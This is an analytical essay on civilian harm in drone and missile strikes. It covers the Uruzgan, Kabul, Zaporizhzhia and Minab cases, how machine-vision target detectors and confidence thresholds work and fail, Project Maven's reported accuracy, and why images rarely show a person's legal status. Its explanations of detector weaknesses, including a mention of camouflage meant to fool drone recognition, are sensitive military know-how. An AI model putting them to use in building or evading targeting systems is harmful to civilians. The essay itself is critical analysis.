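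A pickup truck later joined the cars. The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours as they changed direction several times and stopped for the passengers to pray. Eventually they were about 12 kilometres from the Americans and moving away. That should have counted against an attack, but Stars and Stripes reported that US forces thought the convoy was a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Almost any route could fit that theory, because a flanking force might drive away before turning back.

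At 5.31 a.m. the gunship's commander warned that he had fuel for at most five more minutes unless he was given a target to attack. The ground commander judged the convoy still too far away and decided to wait, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the investigators' interviews. His air controller said they needed positive identification before dropping any bombs. The gunship left three minutes later without firing.

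The strongest doubts came from image analysts watching the Predator's video at another site. They often described the scene as less threatening than the crew did, and they told the crew there were children in the convoy. But they could communicate with the ground force in Afghanistan only through the crew, and the ground force never learned that the analysts had reported children.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed poorly run command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. A summary published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, credits the commander with patience but adds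 that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. Waiting for hours could not correct his understanding because the most important observation was not reaching him.

Helicopter crews called in by the ground force attacked with missiles and then rockets. They stopped when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and radioed that they might have hit civilians. The Predator's crew had failed to accept that the people might be civilians in more than three hours of watching them. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* reports that the investigators counted 23 dead and 12 wounded, although CNA gives 23 as the total number of casualties.

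### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before this strike, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. The Americans were evacuating people from the city and expected another attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), the headquarters responsible, General Kenneth McKenzie said the team had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, in the 36 hours before the strike. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly as part of the expected attack.

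Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8.52 a.m. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours. The video showed it driving around the city, men getting in and out, and people moving bags and jugs. Analysts called the driving evasive, took the careful loading as a sign of explosives, and noted a motorcycle nearby because the intelligence had mentioned one. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers he loaded held water.

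At 4.51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Somebody shut the gate and a man approached the car. The analysts thought the courtyard was a place to prepare the attack and the man was an accomplice. Two minutes later a missile hit the car and killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

After commanders had approved the strike, a new intelligence report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day, which weakened the case for firing at once. According to Krebs, who used the released investigation file, the team went ahead anyway because it did not want to lose sight of the car. One analyst noticed more movement from the house, but too late to react. Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the support teams operating the drones could give the strike team further context only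 by secure chat.

The video also showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led a later investigation, found the child on review but said the child's presence was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", as quoted by the NZ Herald. The strike team had reported only two adult men. After reports of civilian deaths, the team went back over the same footage, this time looking for civilians, and found several partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard.

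The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of Said's findings, attributes the civilian casualties to mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It found no violation of the law of war. Janes reported that Said did not question the intelligence itself, but thought the failure was probably in linking it to that particular house and car.

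McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said that the team had no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a record of what people in a place normally do. These statements can both be true, since eight hours of video showed where the car went on one day but could not show that Ahmadi's stops were part of his job. Krebs notes that the released file contains no sign that anyone tried to identify the driver or check the number plate.

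The Kabul and Gaza harbour strikes failed in different ways. In Kabul, the video showed a child whom nobody noticed, so a second viewer whose only task was to look for civilians might have stopped the strike. In Gaza, some of the people involved watched the recording again after learning that the victims were children, and said they still could not tell that from the video. They had a motive to say so, but the outside expert largely agreed with them. If they were right, another viewer would have helped little, and the operators needed a different camera angle or another source of information.

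Krebs recommends that analysts pass disagreements about an image on to the person making the decision, and that crews routinely compare video with other evidence. The Uruzgan case supports both proposals. The cases provide less support for her argument that the view from above dehumanises people and so turns them into targets. Both the Kabul team and the Gaza operators believed they were looking at fighters, and this mistake is enough to explain their decisions, whatever they felt about the people on the screen.

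### Strikes that people called off

Krebs chose her four cases because investigators had traced mistakes in them to aerial images, and she acknowledges that this sample leaves out successful decisions. A defender of human judgement can fairly reply that people also use long observation and doubt to avoid killing civilians. Even the Uruzgan case offers some evidence for this, since the ground commander let the gunship leave without firing and the helicopter crews stopped their attack when they saw the coloured clothing.

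In 2006 NBC News published a Predator image of about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at an Afghan cemetery. American commanders had decided not to attack because of the location, not because they doubted who the people were. Israel's military has released videos of strikes that it called off after civilians came into view. These show that a person watching live video can stop an attack in time, but the military chose which videos to publish, so they do not show how often this happens.

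Cancelled strikes are much less well documented than mistaken ones. A missile that kills a family leaves bodies and witnesses, and sometimes leads to an investigation whose records a newspaper can sue to obtain. Outsiders can find little evidence of a crew's decision not to fire, and armed forces do not routinely publish how many strikes they call off or why. Low fuel, bad weather or losing track of the target can end an attack as easily as doubt about the target.

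A useful record would list every target a crew considered, including those it rejected, with what each viewer reported and who objected. Somebody would also have to find out who the spared people were. If a crew lets a man with a long object walk away, and nobody learns whether it was a rifle or a spade, nobody can tell whether the crew spared a farmer or a fighter.

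## How well machine vision identifies targets

Software doesn't tire and can check every part of every picture, so it could avoid some of the mistakes that drone crews make. But it also makes mistakes that no trained analyst would, and armed forces have published very little about how often this happens.

### From an image to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. A detector is software that finds objects in such images. To make one, developers collect thousands of images in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it, for example as "tank" or "lorry". They run the images through a very large adjustable formula, compare its boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjust it to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the formula usually works well on new images that resemble the ones used to adjust it.

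A detector learns to identify tanks without being given a definition, using whatever pixel patterns distinguish them from everything else in its training images. These patterns probably include the turret and the gun. They probably also include track marks in sand if most of the tanks in those images stood at the end of such marks.

For each new image, the detector produces many possible boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A further step removes duplicates, so that one tank does not count as five. The software then keeps only the boxes whose score reaches a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. An analyst sees the remaining boxes as outlines around objects on a screen, while an autonomous weapon may start an attack based on one.

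The table uses invented figures to show how the choice of threshold affects the results of a detector that searches video of 100 tanks and many tractors and lorries.

| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 140 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Raising the confidence threshold at which the system labels a vehicle a tank spares more tractor drivers but lets more tanks escape. A better detector makes fewer errors at every threshold, but someone still has to choose one, and so decide how many tanks to let escape for each tractor spared. They may make that choice months before the strike, without knowing where the drone will fly.

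The table also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Two early results from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that a week into combat trials the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may describe different places and versions of the software. But they could both be true of the same software on the same day, if the first is the share of objects found and the second is the share of detections that were wrong. In the top row of the table, the detector finds 95 per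 cent of the tanks, but 60 per cent of its detections are wrong.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first detectors assessed each video frame separately. An object could pass the threshold in one frame and fail in the next, so the box around it flickered on and off. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it.

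The analysts went back to the software after a specialist had worked alongside them and adjusted how it displayed its results. During a later live raid, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom nobody watching had noticed. Software that is wrong more than half the time can still be useful in this role, because an analyst can dismiss a wrong box at a glance. An autonomous weapon with the same error rate would mostly attack the wrong objects.

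### Tanks in the snow

In the best-known comparison between Maven and people, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers identified targets correctly 84 per cent of the time and the software about 60 per cent. The figures have spread mainly through retellings, which disagree about what the test measured. An article on the news platform Nordot says they are rates for identifying a tank, and that the software's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says they are rates for identifying objects, and that the training images came largely from deserts.

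These figures are out of date, since Maven's developers have retrained its software many times. Even in 2024 they were a poor measure of the danger to civilians. If the 60 per cent is a share of tanks, it shows that the software missed or mislabelled four in ten, but not how many tractors it labelled as tanks. A detector with a low threshold for labelling an object a tank could score 90 per cent and endanger farmers far more often than one with a very high threshold that scored 60 per cent.

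The detector's decline in snow matters more than the gap between people and software, because it shows how much a detector's performance can change with the weather. Snow covers a tank's hull, hides its track marks and turns a pale background white. People also find tanks harder to spot in snow, but they know that snow can cover a tank, while a detector trained in deserts has only the patterns that worked there.

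The confidence score does not necessarily fall when this happens. Suppose a developer tests a detector on desert images and finds that 900 of 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. Engineers would call this detector well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right, so an operator can read 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance for desert images. Now suppose the army takes the detector to a snowy region, where only 500 of 1,000 such boxes are right. Each box still has a score of 0.9 because the detector uses the same formula to turn pixels into scores everywhere. The formula does not measure whether new images resemble the ones used in training, unless developers add a separate check.

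A detector can also misidentify objects that were absent from its training images. A combine harvester, for example, is a large machine with a long pipe for unloading grain. If the training images included no harvesters, the detector may give one a high score as a tank, because its bulk and pipe make a tank the closest match among the detector's categories. Raising the score threshold would not reliably prevent this, since incorrect detections may score as high as correct ones.

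Even in familiar weather, the meaning of a detector's score depends on what else is in view. A detector tested on images that were half tanks will be wrong about a larger share of the vehicles it labels as tanks on a road where nearly every vehicle is civilian than it was in testing.

To fix a detector that performs poorly in new conditions, developers collect and label images from those conditions, retrain it, and measure its scores again. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes how the Americans did this after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Manson, Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies to improve the software overnight, and trained it on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find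 targets that the Americans could pass on.

The conditions for retraining were unusually good in that case because the tanks stood in a line on a known road, everyone knew whose they were, and satellites could photograph them repeatedly. The owners of a small drone sent into a town don't have a similar supply of labelled pictures, and they may learn that conditions have changed only after the drone makes mistakes.

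An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people have put plastic sheets round propane tanks to confuse the image recognition of Russian drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It is unclear how well this works. Decoys and camouflage fool people too, but pilots may react differently to the same decoy, while drones with identical software will tend to make the same mistake until somebody retrains them. If an army disguises its lorries as civilian ones, developers on the other side may train their detector to accept civilian-looking lorries as targets, which would indirectly put civilians at risk.

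### From a tank to a civilian

The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, says that algorithms can process more than people can, though not necessarily more accurately, and that they help when the target has a definable signature. Targets vary widely in whether they have one.

Tanks are the easiest of the common targets to identify. A tank is about 3.5 metres wide, so it covers 14 pixels in an image where a person covers two. It also has a distinctive shape, and civilians do not drive tanks. If the detector correctly identifies a tank, the remaining doubt is mostly about whose it is and whether the crew has surrendered. Yet Maven reportedly scored only about 60 per cent at identifying tanks, and 30 per cent in snow.

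Lorries are nearly as easy to find, but finding one is much weaker evidence of a military target, because armies and farmers use the same models. A detector could label every lorry correctly and still not help decide which ones to attack, unless it also picked up markings, cargo or a position in a military column. The early figure of 80 per cent for Maven covered people, vehicles and buildings together and did not measure whether the system could tell which were military.

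People are harder to detect than vehicles because they are smaller, change shape when they crouch or lie down, and easily disappear under trees. Maven beat a team of analysts at this task when it found the person in the bushes, but one case doesn't show how often software would do so. Finding people is also where machine vision could protect civilians most directly. A detector that marks every human figure near a target can prompt the crew to stop, without having to work out who those people are.

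Recognising an armed person requires far more detail, because a rifle and a spade are both narrow. Software may need somewhat more or less detail than a human viewer, but it cannot recover what the camera did not record. When the object is too blurred to identify, a detector may rely on whatever accompanied weapons in its training images, such as a group of men beside a pickup truck. It would then make the same mistake as the soldiers in Kunar who took girls with sickles for fighters. The display can also cause errors. Hendrix's interview describes the Maven team choosing between drawing a box round a person and covering the person with a coloured blob, which could have hidden a weapon on the shoulder. None of the Maven figures above measures how well the software recognises armed people.

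The hardest label is "civilian", because it describes a person's legal status and not a visible object. A detector trained on pictures of people labelled as civilians would learn their clothes, their ages and where they stood. To measure its accuracy, a tester would have to find out who each person really was, which the labelled pictures cannot show.

Newer models that process both images and text seem to avoid the limits of fixed labels. A user can show one a picture and ask whether the men are carrying weapons or whether the crowd looks like a funeral. Such a model can use far more context than a detector with twenty labels, but it works from the same pixels and can give a fluent, detailed answer about an object that nobody could identify from the image. Testers would have to check its answers against drone video whose contents are known, as they would a detector's boxes.

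Manson said in March 2026 that language models in Maven were speeding up the steps after targets are found in the images, not finding the targets themselves. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, cites Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, who said that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. This could expose some errors, for example when a supposed missile launcher turns up every morning at a building site. But if a detector labels ten farm lorries as military, a language model that receives only the labels may pass on the error and report a convoy.

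### What armed forces claim

Most of the recent official evidence on Maven concerns speed. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image analysis. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, said that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official called the models' speed the best measure of the year's progress and said that delays had improved by 80 per cent. CSIS reports that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. It also reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

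These are real gains if the figures are right, but a team that finds targets faster can also misidentify them faster. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since those exercises but gives no accuracy figure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software separates objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but this is a developer's account of its own product. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had also begun to accredit models against its own criteria and had approved two, one of them from its own Maven programme.

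Outsiders can do little to check how accurately Maven identifies targets. Kraus writes that its budget is secret and that the programme has been exempt for years from the law that lets reporters request government records. Much of what the public knows about its errors comes from Manson's interviews. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon itself lacks the tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be and how well they will cope with new conditions. If so, even an honest accuracy figure from a test range would be a poor guide to how they will perform in the next war.

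The most specific recent evidence is about software on the drone itself, where machine vision matters most for autonomous weapons. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on American drones had not been successful. Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and in a demonstration in the summer of 2025 the algorithms could sometimes recognise a destroyer. Late software, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone then hampered the effort. Recognising a destroyer only sometimes is a poor result, because warships are among the largest and most distinctive targets and are usually seen against a plain background.

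Some officials may accept a detector that cannot tell one ship from another. As Manson described their reasoning, commercial ships in a war with China would have had time to leave a declared section of sea, so anything still there would count as hostile. This plan relies on the warning and the boundary to protect civilians, and the detector only has to find something afloat. It would not protect a fishing boat that never received the warning. The same detector would be useless in a busy strait, where protecting civilians would depend entirely on recognising the ship.

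Manufacturers and governments in the war in Ukraine make larger claims. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its guidance module makes drones two to five times as likely to hit, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Even if independent tests confirmed this, a hit rate measures only whether a drone struck the object it had locked on to, so striking a locked-on ambulance would count as a hit. Ukraine also credits its Avengers platform with 12,000 finds a week, but that figure counts the software's detections whether or not they were correct.

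Reports of fully autonomous attacks have the same gap. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that two years ago ten of its quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats the account with the caution "if true". The attack would prove that a drone can find and kill people by itself, but not that it can tell civilians from fighters, because the instructions did not ask for that. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that more recent autonomous tests in occupied Crimea, against fuel stores and military equipment, killed no civilians, but only Ukraine has vouched for that.

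Supporters of Maven also claim that it would have prevented past disasters. Kraus quotes one team member who wrote that the ten Afghans killed by the Kabul strike of August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the software. The claim has some merit, because a box around the child whom the strike team missed would have contradicted the team's count of the people there, even if the software could not identify the child. But if the software had also marked every shadow in the courtyard, the team might have learned to ignore its boxes. To settle the matter, somebody would have to run the software of that time on the Kabul footage and on hours of similar footage in which no child appears.

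The 2024 figures show that the machine could be worse than a human, at least at identifying tanks, although another member of the team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

According to fuller accounts of the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, the drone never reached the petrol station that brief accounts describe it hitting.

About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards the city that day without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them to a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, tried to run as it came towards her and died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries.

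Russian operators chose the city, the petrol station and the time of launch. The drone's software then had to steer by comparing the ground with stored images, find an object it had been trained to attack and dive at it. Ukrainian specialists who read the code say the training covered propane tanks, and they think these were the likely target.

All of this comes from *The New York Times* and its Ukrainian sources. The physical evidence is suggestive. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could control them, and they carried small Nvidia computers able to run image recognition. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the reporters' photographs were its own. But Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper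 *Rzeczpospolita*, reports that the two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. It adds that a missing antenna alone proves little, since a drone can follow a programmed route without choosing a target.

The code is therefore the strongest evidence that the software could select its own target, but outsiders have only the Ukrainian account of what it contains. It can show what the drone was able to attack, but less about what, if anything, the fatal drone had selected when it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, calls the strike the first documented case of civilians dying from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting, though in the Polish account she says this is true only if the findings are confirmed.

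If they are correct, the immediate cause of the deaths was a flight error. The drone failed to turn or climb in time to avoid a building. A cruise missile without image recognition could have crashed the same way, and so could a drone whose pilot misjudged the height of the roof.

There is no evidence that the software made a recognition error, such as mistaking a person for a propane tank or an apartment block for a petrol station. It may have found what its developers trained it to find. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian specialist, believes they trained it in virtual reality. If so, the detector had to cope with the differences between simulated and real scenes, but we cannot tell from the crash whether it did.

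Humans chose the target. Whether the station was a lawful target depended on facts that a propane tank detector could not have established, such as whether the station supplied military fuel to Russia's enemies. If the drone had cleared the building and hit the tanks, every part of the software would have worked as intended, and the explosion might have killed more people than the crash did.

A better propane-tank detector would therefore not have saved the three people who died. Software that detected people might have saved them, if the developers had also programmed the drone to turn away from people. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building, or noticed people near it and called off the attack. But an operator whose only task was to approve the tanks as a target would have been confirming a choice that the people who sent the drone had already made.

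## What a picture cannot show about civilians

A person studying a picture of the Zaporizhzhia petrol station could not have judged whether it was a lawful target any better than the drone's software could. An image often doesn't show who is a lawful target, because people gain or lose legal protection through their role and conduct, and a camera records mainly shape and movement. Tests that compare how well people and software judge images depend on the answer being in the image.

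### Who the person is

Even a perfect view of a man carrying a rifle does not show whether he is a civilian. In Yemen, Afghanistan and Iraq, many shepherds, shopkeepers and guards own guns for protection. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led authorities in Iraq let people keep Kalashnikov-type rifles at home. An armed civilian is still a civilian until he takes a direct part in the fighting, so an armed man's status depends on whose orders he follows or what he does with the gun. A Reaper crew with hours to watch may see an armed shepherd go back to his goats, but the pilot of a one-way drone will probably see only the rifle.

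Conversely, a fighter without a uniform can look like a civilian. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on when people lose civilian protection treats someone whose regular job in an armed group is to fight as a lawful target at any time, even when he is unarmed and eating with his family. It normally treats the group's cooks and recruiters as civilians. The United States takes a wider view of who belongs to an armed group, so two allies could watch the same cook and disagree about whether he is a lawful target. The evidence about a person's role comes from informants, intercepted calls and captured documents. An operator can check that the man on the screen is the one the intelligence staff mean, but usually cannot check whether they are right about his role.

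Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are even harder to identify, because their status can change within a day. Under the ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to do so in support of one side and against the other. This last condition concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. Civilians lose their protection while they prepare for the act, travel to and from it, and carry it out.

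The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who drives a lorry full of ammunition. He is taking a direct part in hostilities if he is delivering it to a gun crew in action, but not if he is driving it from a factory to a port. The lorry is a lawful target on both journeys because of its cargo, but on the second the driver's death counts as civilian harm. The crates and the driver look the same each time, so an operator could not tell the journeys apart from a better picture of the lorry, but might do so by following it to its destination or from an intercepted order.

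Long observation can even mislead an analyst. A farmer who joins a mortar attack at dawn and is ploughing by noon has regained his protection from attack, unless he fights so regularly that fighting has become his role. An analyst who saw him at dawn may keep treating him as a fighter.

A picture helps most with surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded or ill to defend himself, provided that he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. People who surrender want the enemy to see it, so they raise their hands or wave something white. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone, and Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to one. Software could learn these gestures, but developers would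 have to think to include them and would have few real examples to train it on. A detector trained only to find soldiers would correctly label a man with his hands up as a soldier but would not detect that he was surrendering.

Soldiers may recognise a surrender and still attack. In February 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them, according to US military logs that WikiLeaks later released. The crew had recognised the surrender correctly, and the dispute since has been about the lawyer's reading of the rule.

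Wounds are much harder to judge from the air. A man lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or waiting to shoot, and whether it is legal to attack him depends on whether he can still defend himself. A medic beside him could tell. A drone operator can watch for movement and for a weapon within reach, but the man's stillness alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

### Inferring status from behaviour

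An attacker who doesn't know who the people on a screen are may try to infer it from what they do. American officials called attacks based on such inferences signature strikes, because they relied on a pattern of behaviour rather than a known identity. The CIA carried out many of them in Pakistan.

Loading and firing a rocket launcher is close to conclusive evidence that people are taking part in the fighting, whoever they are. Fighters also often travel in armed groups, visit suspect houses or dig beside roads at night, but how much each of these proves depends on how many civilians do the same. A farmer may dig at night because that is when his village gets water.

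On 17 March 2011 American drones attacked an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, in north-western Pakistan, and killed about 40 people. US officials said the men were heavily armed and behaved like militants. Survivors and Pakistani officials said most were elders and other local men who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, and that a few Taliban members also attended. A sharper picture would have shown more clearly how the men sat and whether they had guns, but those details would have fitted both accounts. The useful evidence was outside the picture, in the notice of the meeting that the organisers said they had given the local army post days before.

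A wrong inference can persist despite a clear image because the image confirms only the observation behind it. The viewer sees that the men are armed and have gathered, and becomes more confident that they are militants. To test that inference, the viewer has to think of an innocent explanation and look for something that would be different if that explanation were true.

A civilian mistaken for a combatant can also remain recorded as one after the strike. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the US government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, most mistakes are recorded as successes. If developers then trained software on those records, it would learn to repeat the inference and would score well when tested against them. Israel's Lavender system also automated an inference from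 behaviour, rating people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants.

### Estimating who is nearby

Even when the target is certainly a fighter, the attacker has to consider everyone around him. The American military does this with a collateral damage estimate, using a method the Joint Staff set out in a 2009 instruction. In an invented example, the target is a workshop where fighters assemble rockets, and a block of flats stands 30 metres away.

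1. **Target.** Planners confirm what the workshop is, mark its boundaries and check the no-strike list.
2. **Weapon effect.** They draw a circle round the aim point to show how far the weapon could do harm, allowing for blast, fragments and aiming error. For the bomb they first consider, the radius is 50 metres.
3. **Nearby buildings.** They list the civilian buildings inside the circle. It covers 600 square metres of floor space in the flats.
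4. **Remedies.** They look for a way to keep the flats out of the circle. They might choose a smaller weapon, move the aim point to the far side of the workshop, or set the fuse so that the bomb explodes below ground.
5. **Expected occupants.** If the flats are still at risk, planners turn to tables of how many people such buildings usually hold. At five people per 100 square metres at night, 30 people are within reach. If half of them would be killed or hurt, the estimate is 15. By day, with one person per 100 square metres, it is 3.
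6. **Approval.** The estimate determines how senior the commander who approves the attack must be.

In this example, using a small missile with a 20-metre radius lowers the estimate from 15 to zero, and a more junior commander can then approve the attack. This benefits the people in the flats, but the estimate changed without anybody counting who was there.

The tables describe an ordinary day, but war drives people into cellars and relatives' homes. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers. The US military's investigation found that 101 civilians sheltering inside had died, along with four next door. The planners had not known anyone was sheltering there, and cloud had prevented surveillance of the building for two days. In clear weather, a drone might have seen people going in, but no ordinary camera could have counted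 them once they were inside. The investigators said the bomb had set off explosives stored by Islamic State, but some residents disputed this. The 2009 method does not include such secondary explosions because planners cannot predict them consistently.

The tables also leave out unknown passers-by, such as a family walking past the workshop. A look shortly before the strike, by an operator or by software that marks human figures, is valuable for spotting them, though it would not help the people indoors.

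The estimate also depends on the label in step one. If a building is labeled an arms depot, planners have no reason to look up how many children are inside.

### How many deaths a target is worth

Even if a machine could report with certainty that an attack would kill a mortar crew and four civilians, the commander would still have to decide whether four deaths were excessive relative to the military advantage. Better recognition improves the count of civilians and sometimes the identification of the target, but it does not establish the target's military value. The same mortar matters more if it is shelling a crowded evacuation route than if its crew is about to retreat. People who know all the facts can still disagree. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were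 unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm.

Those who would give machines a larger role reply that people can make much of this judgement beforehand, for example by setting Schmitt's cautious limit for each type of target. A commander might allow no expected civilian harm for a lorry and a small amount for a rocket launcher about to fire, and make both limits expire at midnight. The commander could set them with a lawyer, without the time pressure of a drone's limited battery, and others could review them afterwards. Armed forces already use numbers in a related way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, attacks expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld.

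That number determined who had to decide on an attack, not how many deaths were acceptable. An attack expected to kill five civilians fell well below it but would still have been unlawful if the target was one unimportant rifleman. Limits for each type of target are better, but they depend on the commander correctly guessing the target's military value at the time the weapon finds it. A tank may be part of an attack when the commander sets the limit and abandoned an hour later.

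The reply works best when the weapon may attack only if the expected civilian harm is zero. Nobody then has to weigh lives against military advantage while the weapon is in flight, though many lawful targets escape. But the expectation of zero harm has to be correct. It may be correct in a desert, but in a town that judgment requires knowing who is indoors, which the camera cannot show.

### The school in Minab

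On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The investigation relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

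The strike used a Tomahawk cruise missile, not a drone. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates loaded before launch, with no pilot watching the target on a screen. The school is a useful comparison because the attackers got its use wrong even though it was unusually easy to discover.

The missiles seem to have hit what the planners aimed at. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded from the damage that accurate guided weapons had struck separate buildings directly, and Amnesty International counted 12 other structures hit in the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. According to The Washington Post (2026), officials had thought the school was an arms depot.

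That belief once had some basis. Satellite images showed the building inside the military compound in 2013, but by 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Yet Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the building still dated from when it was part of the base. Officers at US Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the target coordinates, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

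The military had at least two chances to correct the record. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, the targeting platform displayed alerts that old records needed checking. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that commanders set these alerts aside to save time. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until later. That order makes sense for finding launchers, which can move, but it protects civilians poorly because a fixed building can become a school.

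Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error and was unlikely to be new technology. The officials in the later Bloomberg investigation said some staff had relied too much on Maven, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could all be true if people failed to correct the record and then relied on the software to flag the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI decided by itself to attack the school. It also reports that the Central Command chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people kept the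 final authority over what to attack.

Whether a second review would have helped depends on what the reviewer could see. The officials preparing the target used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image of that age should have shown the 2016 fence and the 2018 playground. It may have been older than the officials thought, or too coarse, or it may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school. If the school really was not visible, a second reviewer could not have found the mistake from the same image.

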